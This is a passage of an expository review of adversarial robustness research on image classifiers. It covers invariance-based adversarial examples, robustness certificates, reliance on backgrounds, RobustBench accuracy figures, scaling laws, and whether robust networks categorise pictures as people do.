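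All of Chen and colleagues' networks were ResNet-18s with at most 200 classes. A vision transformer can combine information from distant tiles of a picture in its first layer, so adversarial training might concentrate its reliance on certain tiles, or spread it more widely than in a convolutional network. The Gini value for blocks would test this better than the one for pixels, alongside a comparison of covering the top-ranked tiles with grey squares and covering random tiles of the same object.

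## Does training against tiny changes make classifiers miss changes that matter?

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same label to every image within a set distance of a training image. This helps only if all those images have the same true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that they often don't. In one of their examples, changing 20 of a digit's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A network that keeps its original label of 3 under every change of 20 pixels will wrongly label the new image a 3.

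### When the budget includes a change of class

Tramèr and colleagues call ordinary adversarial examples sensitivity-based. A change within the budget alters the network's answer, and the definition assumes that the true class stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true class changes but the network's answer doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues require this change to fit within the budget too. Without a limit, any 3 that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8. An image that people can't label doesn't count as an invariance-based example.

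The smallest perturbation that changes the true class of an image x has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different class}\}$$

Suppose changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 sideways changes 80 pixels and leaves it a 3. A network that keeps its answer under any change of up to 80 pixels handles the shift correctly but still calls the 5 a 3. A network that is robust only to changes of up to ten pixels can recognise the 5, but the shift may fool it. No limit on the number of changed pixels rules out both mistakes, because the harmless change alters more pixels than the one that matters.

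A better measure of distance would make every harmless change to an image smaller than every change that alters its class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could keep one example of each digit and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, gives two illustrations. A classifier that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its answer, but it misses every change of class. A more realistic classifier first turns each pixel black or white, whichever is closer. Most pixels in these digits are already nearly black or white, so an ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 rarely has any effect. But the classifier also erases a grey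 stroke of brightness 0.4 that a person would see as turning a 1 into a 4.

### Turning one digit into another

To change an image's class automatically by altering only a few pixels, Tramèr and colleagues took training images of other digits, rotated, shifted, slanted and resized them slightly, and chose the one closest to the original image. Copying every pixel that differed would have changed more than necessary, so they grouped these pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative network to pick the most convincing result. The successful images differed from the originals by 26 pixels on average.

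For ℓ∞ changes, they moved each pixel towards its value in an image of another digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. None of these methods used the networks under test, so the researchers could test every network on the same images.

Forty people then labelled the images. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The automatic method succeeded on 55% of images with sparse changes, 21% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 37% with a budget of 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded on 26% of images at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automatic method missed many possible class changes at the larger budget.

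The table shows how often each network agreed with people on the new label, counting only automatically generated images whose class had changed. All four networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Network | Sparse changes | ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 | ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
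| Binary-ABS, which turns pixels black or white and compares the result with a model of each digit | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ℓ∞ figures come from only about 21 images at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, and the standard network had a different design from the others. Even the standard network missed two thirds of the changes at 0.3, so adversarial training seems to worsen an existing fault.

Tramèr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training one network design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets missed more of the changes that altered an image's true class. The network trained with a budget of 0.2 missed more of these changes at 0.3 than a standard network did, even though it was only 6% accurate under PGD attacks at 0.3. Training had made it too invariant to changes beyond its budget without protecting it much against attacks of that size.

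### A proof that guarantees a wrong answer

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's prediction for a particular image. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper limit.

For a linear classifier, the margin and the weights are enough to prove that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. For a deep network, one method computes a range that must contain each unit's value. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.7 and 0.2 and the budget is 0.1. The first can then vary from 0.6 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3, so a unit that subtracts the second from the first must give a value between 0.3 and 0.7. The method carries these ranges through every layer. If the lowest computed score for "3" is above the highest computed score for every other digit, the prediction can't change. The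 computed ranges are often wider than the true ones, so an image may be robust even if the method can't prove it.

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automatic images at that budget, including those whose class hadn't changed. Its label matched the original label for 96% of the images, but matched people's label for only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

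The proof is correct, but it only shows that the network will keep classifying the picture as a 3, not that the picture will still be a 3. If a change within the allowed size turns the picture into a 5, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

### Patterns that are too robust

Networks like this still do well on ordinary test digits, so they must be using patterns that predict the class in that dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest one example, the number of bright pixels. This is probably a poor way to recognise an 8 in handwriting generally, but it works fairly well on this set of neatly centred digits, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 doesn't remove the pattern. They call such patterns overly robust. Unlike fragile patterns, these survive changes that alter the true class.

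They formalise this with a problem in which the true class z is +1 or −1, and the first two measurements are

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12(1+1/k)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

People judge the class by the sign of x₁ alone. The input also includes x₂, which becomes less reliable as k grows, and d weak, noisy clues. In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, for example, x₂ indicates the right class only 50.5% of the time. But researchers who collect a dataset tend to leave out unusual images, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ is right about 95% of the time.

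Tramèr and colleagues prove that a classifier using only x₂ has an accuracy above 1 − α/2 on this dataset, even under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.99. This is because x₂ is always +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. But any change larger than 0.5 can reverse x₁, which also reverses the true class. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can therefore always make this classifier disagree with people.

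They also prove that, if a few of the dataset's labels are wrong, the most accurate classifier has the opposite fault. It uses the weak clues as well as x₁, and an attack of size proportional to 1/√d can make it wrong every time. A classifier that used only x₁ would have neither fault.

This suggests training on images whose misleading measurements vary at random. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this by rotating and shifting the digits before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still missed more changes to a digit's class than a standard network did.

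### Does a smaller budget avoid the conflict?

One objection is that the budgets used for digits are far too large. A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 usually used for photographs. If the budget is smaller than any change that alters the true class, a network can predict the same class for every change within the budget and still be right.

The evidence on photographs mostly supports this reply. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In other work, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255 and may already be too invariant. All these changes are at least twice as large as the usual budget.

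The same is true of their ℓ2 examples. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph took a change of size 19, while training commonly allows changes of up to about 3. Replacing an object that fills less of the picture would take a smaller change, so a limit that is safe for most photographs may not be safe for all.

However, a small budget may not remove the problem completely. On digits, even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 missed more changes of class than standard networks did. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs once researchers can train networks that resist much larger changes. They chose digits because researchers had trained such networks only on digits.

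### Changes to shape, colour and location

Researchers can also test the effects of adversarial training on photographs by making large changes that don't alter the class. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) makes such changes using BigGAN, a network that generates photographs. Changing the activations in BigGAN's early layers alters coarse properties such as an object's shape, colour or location, while changing those in later layers alters edges and textures.

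They looked for the smallest change to the activations that made a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. Five people judged whether the picture still showed the original class. The table gives the average size of the changes that fooled each classifier. Sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
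| Standard ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Standard EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ℓ2) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made a ResNet-50 at least 13 times harder to fool with fine changes, but easier to fool with coarse ones, which needed to be only about a third as large as before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that standard networks rely mainly on texture, whereas adversarially trained ones have learned to ignore it and so depend more on coarse properties, some of which are also unreliable.

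These networks react to coarse changes that don't matter, which is a different failure from the one Tramèr and colleagues found, where networks ignored changes that did. Part of the effect may also come from smaller margins, since the adversarially trained networks were only 55 to 58% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the standard ResNet-50. On handwritten digits, adversarial training didn't affect how networks responded to coarse changes, perhaps because coarse and fine changes differ little in such small, simple images.

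### Relying on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested one kind of coarse evidence, the background, which is a spurious cue: it tends to appear with the class in the training pictures but isn't part of the object. They argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such cues, because an attacker has only one target if the network uses only the object.

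Suppose a linear classifier can use one measurement of the object and three of the background, and all four have the same value in any given training picture. If it uses only the object, with a weight of 1, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can move its score by 0.5. If it gives all four measurements a weight of 0.25, its score on ordinary pictures is the same, but the attack can move it by only 0.25. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favours using the background, and so does training against ℓ1 attacks.

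An ℓ∞ attacker can change all four measurements by 0.5 at once, which moves the score by 0.5 whether the classifier uses the object or the background, so using the background has no advantage. It does have an advantage if the background measurements are on a larger scale. If one is three times as large as the object's, the classifier can use it alone with a weight of 1/3, and the attack then moves the score by only 0.17.

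Experiments on ImageNet networks roughly fit this theory. Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones on pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in a standard network for nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

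This reliance reduces accuracy only when the background stops matching the class. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and background alike, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as standard networks. They lost a larger proportion than standard networks on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual places. ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles, so the background may not explain all of the loss.

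A spurious cue can even improve robustness while it still predicts the class. Moayeri and colleagues gave most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes a red tint and most in the other five a green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate a standard network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) support part of this account in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They also found that training on attacked data increased reliance on a spurious cue when the cue was strongly tied to the class and easier to learn than the real evidence. But training against ℓ∞ attacks could reduce this reliance if the cue was only moderately tied to the class, or if the real evidence was easier to learn. This may help explain why Moayeri and colleagues found that some networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks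 relied on backgrounds less than standard networks did, a result their own theory couldn't explain. However, Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on artificial data, and they note that it is hard to measure how easily a network can learn each cue in real photographs.

Object size probably matters too. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, pasted objects of different sizes onto backgrounds 224 pixels wide. Switching from the original background to one from another class lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 65.9% to 46.6% when objects were 112 pixels wide, and from 38.6% to 8.7% when they were 56 pixels wide. Repeating this test on adversarially trained networks would show whether their extra reliance on backgrounds is also worse for small objects.

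## How robust are today's classifiers, and do they see as people do?

Researchers track progress against dense attacks on a public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on it had a robust accuracy of 65.87% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%, and a standard network got every attacked picture wrong. Three published defences had a clean accuracy above 90% but a robust accuracy below 2%.

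By July 2026 the best figure had risen to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers to show how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

| Pictures and budget | Models | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Ten most robust models, average clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
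|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 93.80% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 74.87% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% |

Even on CIFAR-10, an attack overturns about a fifth of the best model's correct answers. Attacks on ImageNet are allowed changes only half as large, so accuracy under attack there would be lower at CIFAR-10's limit of 8/255. The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the best current work.

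### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

The ten most robust ImageNet models average 13 points below the best ordinary model, but adversarial training doesn't account for the whole gap. The best ordinary model, CoCa, was trained on billions of images, while nearly all the robust ones used only the standard training set. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the robust models averaged 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, 7.6 lower on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100.

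These figures have problems too. For about half of the models, Bunzel used the clean accuracy of a related design because nobody had published it for the exact one. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking also trained on extra data, which probably hides some of the clean accuracy lost by making a model robust.

Robust models now sacrifice less clean accuracy than they used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Among CIFAR-10 models evaluated under the ℓ∞ budget, the one that loses the least clean accuracy combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches about 95%.

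Robust accuracy also describes only the worst case. If one in 10,000 random perturbations changes a network's answer to a picture, and an attacker can find it, the picture counts as a failure. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured how often the answer stays the same under random perturbations, which would be 99.99% of the time for this picture. They compared 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually improved both measures, and by more than methods designed for random perturbations, though those methods kept more clean accuracy.

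### Does robustness need more data?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it resisted nearly every attack on its training pictures. This robustness carried over poorly to new pictures, where the network's accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack.

To explain this, they studied two classes of random points in d dimensions:

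$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$$

Here y is +1 or −1, θ is the mean of class +1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each value is then mostly noise, but the values together identify the class very reliably.

A simple classifier can use one training example from class +1 as its list of weights. On new examples of that class, its score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never makes a mistake. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who changes every input value by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer.

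If the classifier averages ten training examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The score still averages 10,000, but the same attack now lowers it by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time under attack. The extra examples hardly improve accuracy without an attack, which was already close to perfect, but they remove weights that only an attacker could use.

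Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this need for more examples. When the noise is of order d^¼, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but resisting an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can take a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With far fewer examples, every method under attack does about as badly as guessing.

The same theory also explains why handwritten digits are easier to defend than photographs. In another artificial problem, every value is exactly +1 or −1, much as most pixels in the digits are nearly black or white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes the perturbation entirely and doesn't need the extra data. On real digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, adding this rounding step came close to the best robustness then known. Photographs contain many intermediate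 values, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

### Does robustness need more parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that current networks may have too few parameters (weights) to be robust. Their theorem concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. A function with a small constant is smooth, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change its output by a given amount.

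Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples with d values each, and some of the labels are noisy. If it fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to factors that depend on the noise and on how closely the network fits. With as many parameters as examples, a network can fit the labels but has a Lipschitz constant of order √d, or 28 for digits with 784 pixels. To keep the constant near 1, it needs about d times as many parameters.

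The proof relies on isoperimetry, which implies that a smooth function of many variables has nearly the same value on most of the data, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The chance that one particular function matches all n labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with p parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

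To apply the law to real pictures, Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which pictures really vary. For 60,000 handwritten digits and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law fits these results only loosely, but much better than the old rule of one parameter per example.

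Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call this highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the numbers chosen. They count 14 million pictures, but the usual training set for 1,000 classes has about 1.2 million. They also assume an effective dimension in the thousands, although they cite an estimate of 40. With 1.2 million pictures and a dimension of 40, the law requires only 48 million parameters. The most robust ImageNet model in the table is built on Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million parameters. That is between the two estimates, so we can't tell from the law whether the model is too small.

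Later papers have tried to relax the assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for networks with several outputs, as most classifiers have, and for training examples that aren't independent. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that the limit for general data is then only of order $n^{1/d}$. For 60,000 digits ($n$) with 784 pixels each ($d$), this is about 1.01, which hardly restricts anything. The claim that robustness needs very large networks therefore depends on photographs being spread out in roughly the way isoperimetry requires.

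The law also gives only a minimum, so a large network can still be fragile. And the law does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise.

### A ceiling near human performance

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much more data and more parameters help in practice. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, made by image generators of varying quality. For perfectly realistic training pictures, their main formula for the loss is

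$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the loss never falls below E.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point above the previous record. The study's largest network trained on 500 million pictures and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

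The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's largest training run used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks tested, which had robust accuracy below 75%. It also assumes that designs and training methods stay the same.

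To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. They got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than for the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the pictures harder for people too. If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

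The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Some had become ambiguous. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same answer as the network, and that answer differed from the label. For example, both might now give a different animal for a picture labelled "horse". The benchmark counts the network's answer as an error, although it agrees with what people see. A network that still answered "horse" would be marked correct despite missing a change of class, which is the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues warn about.

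This weakens the earlier reply that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what a photograph shows. In pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, that budget seems large enough to do so for about 7% of the test set when the attacker targets a very robust network.

Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. That figure is somewhat too high, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's errors, so any others stayed in the test. The study also relied on three people who knew its purpose. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, since the formula doesn't include anything about people.

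### Larger models under visible changes

Many current vision models train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, usually without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, including CLIP and other models trained on pictures with text, such as SigLIP and PaliGemma. The attacks were visible changes that leave the object recognisable, such as shifted colours, semi-transparent geometric shapes laid over the picture, blur, and artistic renderings of the same kind of object. The researchers didn't tailor these changes to any model or limit their size, so the results aren't comparable with RobustBench.

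Zimmerli and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change. This share was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. But larger models tend to train on more data. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the share by only about 0.5 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 12.5.

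The largest version of DINOv2 did best, with a failure rate of 10.3%. Two versions of SigLIP came close, but they had trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of images and captions collected from the web, though the models also differ in size and design.

*Robustness Tokens* found that DINOv2 is also extremely vulnerable to small computed perturbations. A model can therefore cope well with large visible changes and still be oversensitive to tiny ones. The SCAM test showed that written words in a picture can also mislead vision-language models.

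Zimmerli and colleagues also asked six people to name objects behind the geometric shapes, choosing from ten classes. The participants were right more than 93% of the time even when the shapes were most opaque. At that opacity, the best models tested still misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. An ordinary ResNet-50 did much worse but came close to people after further training on pictures with such shapes. That training helped with new arrangements of shapes but not with new colours.

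### Are people swayed by small perturbations?

Adversarial examples are usually defined on the assumption that the perturbation doesn't affect people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing people perturbed pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asking them to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". They had computed the perturbations on several networks at once, after adding a step to imitate the blur of the human eye. People made more mistakes on these pictures than when the same perturbation was added upside down. The flipped perturbation is equally large but no longer fits the picture, so noise alone can't explain the extra mistakes.

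Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks computed on ordinary networks fooled people only when viewing time was short. A brief look gives people little time to correct a first impression.

Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without a time limit in 2023. They showed two copies of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although the photograph did not show one. People picked the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

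This result shows that people have some sensitivity to such perturbations, but not that the perturbations fool them. When enough people choose between two nearly identical pictures, their choices can reveal a very slight preference. The same people would have no trouble naming the object in either picture, whereas a standard network may give the wrong name with great confidence.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations of small ℓ2 size to change what people saw in high-resolution ImageNet photographs. The perturbations fooled people more easily when they were made by attacking a robust network, which suggests that robust networks rely more on patterns that people also use.

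### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

If adversarial training makes networks use the patterns people use, robust networks should also agree with people about pictures unlike those in their training data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures that two robust classifiers label differently, so at least one classifier must disagree with what a person sees.

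They used four ImageNet networks trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, two of them convolutional and two of them transformers. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, A and B, and searched for a picture x that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. If the first network gives A a probability of 0.9 and the second gives B the same, the total is 0.21. If the second gives B only 0.1, the total is 2.41. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, the image generator, instead of changing pixels directly, so the results contained shapes that looked like objects and not just static.

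The search produced 1,008 pictures, using eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and stating how sure they were, so each picture received ten judgments. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice.

| Predictor | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures built to divide it from another | 48.6 to 51.3% |
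| Majority of the other people, on the same pictures | 85.0 to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks, on pictures built to divide two others | 64.6 to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the pictures | 60.7 to 73.2% |

The networks agreed with people about as often as a coin toss would, even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way. Reznik and colleagues selected the pictures for disagreement, so these are not average error rates. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same four networks are 71 to 80% accurate with 1,000 classes to choose from.

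The design also fixes the average over all four networks in the top row at 50%. On each picture, the two networks give opposite answers, so a person always agrees with exactly one of them. Individual networks could still have scored well above or below 50%. Simulations by Reznik and colleagues confirmed that a network that classified the pictures as people do could have matched them about 86% of the time, and the others would then have scored lower. None of the four clearly matched people's choices better than the rest.

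The bottom row avoids this problem because the 17 other networks were not used to make the pictures. These networks partly agree with people, matching individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. However, the pictures were chosen because robust networks disagree on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on a more typical set.

The result is compatible with the evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. In earlier work with digits and CIFAR-10, Tal Golan and colleagues built pictures that standard and robust networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust ones. Adversarial training can help and still leave a large gap, because it only requires a network to give consistent answers within a small distance of its training pictures. Most of the generated pictures probably lie well outside that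 distance, where the training doesn't constrain the boundaries between classes.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. All of them ranked near the top of RobustBench, so the comparison can't show whether weakly robust networks would agree less. It does suggest that a few more points of robust accuracy won't make a classifier see more as people do. Reznik and colleagues think classifiers that learn what each class looks like, instead of only how to tell classes apart, may do better. In Golan's tests on small pictures, such classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones did, but it is unknown whether they would on ImageNet.
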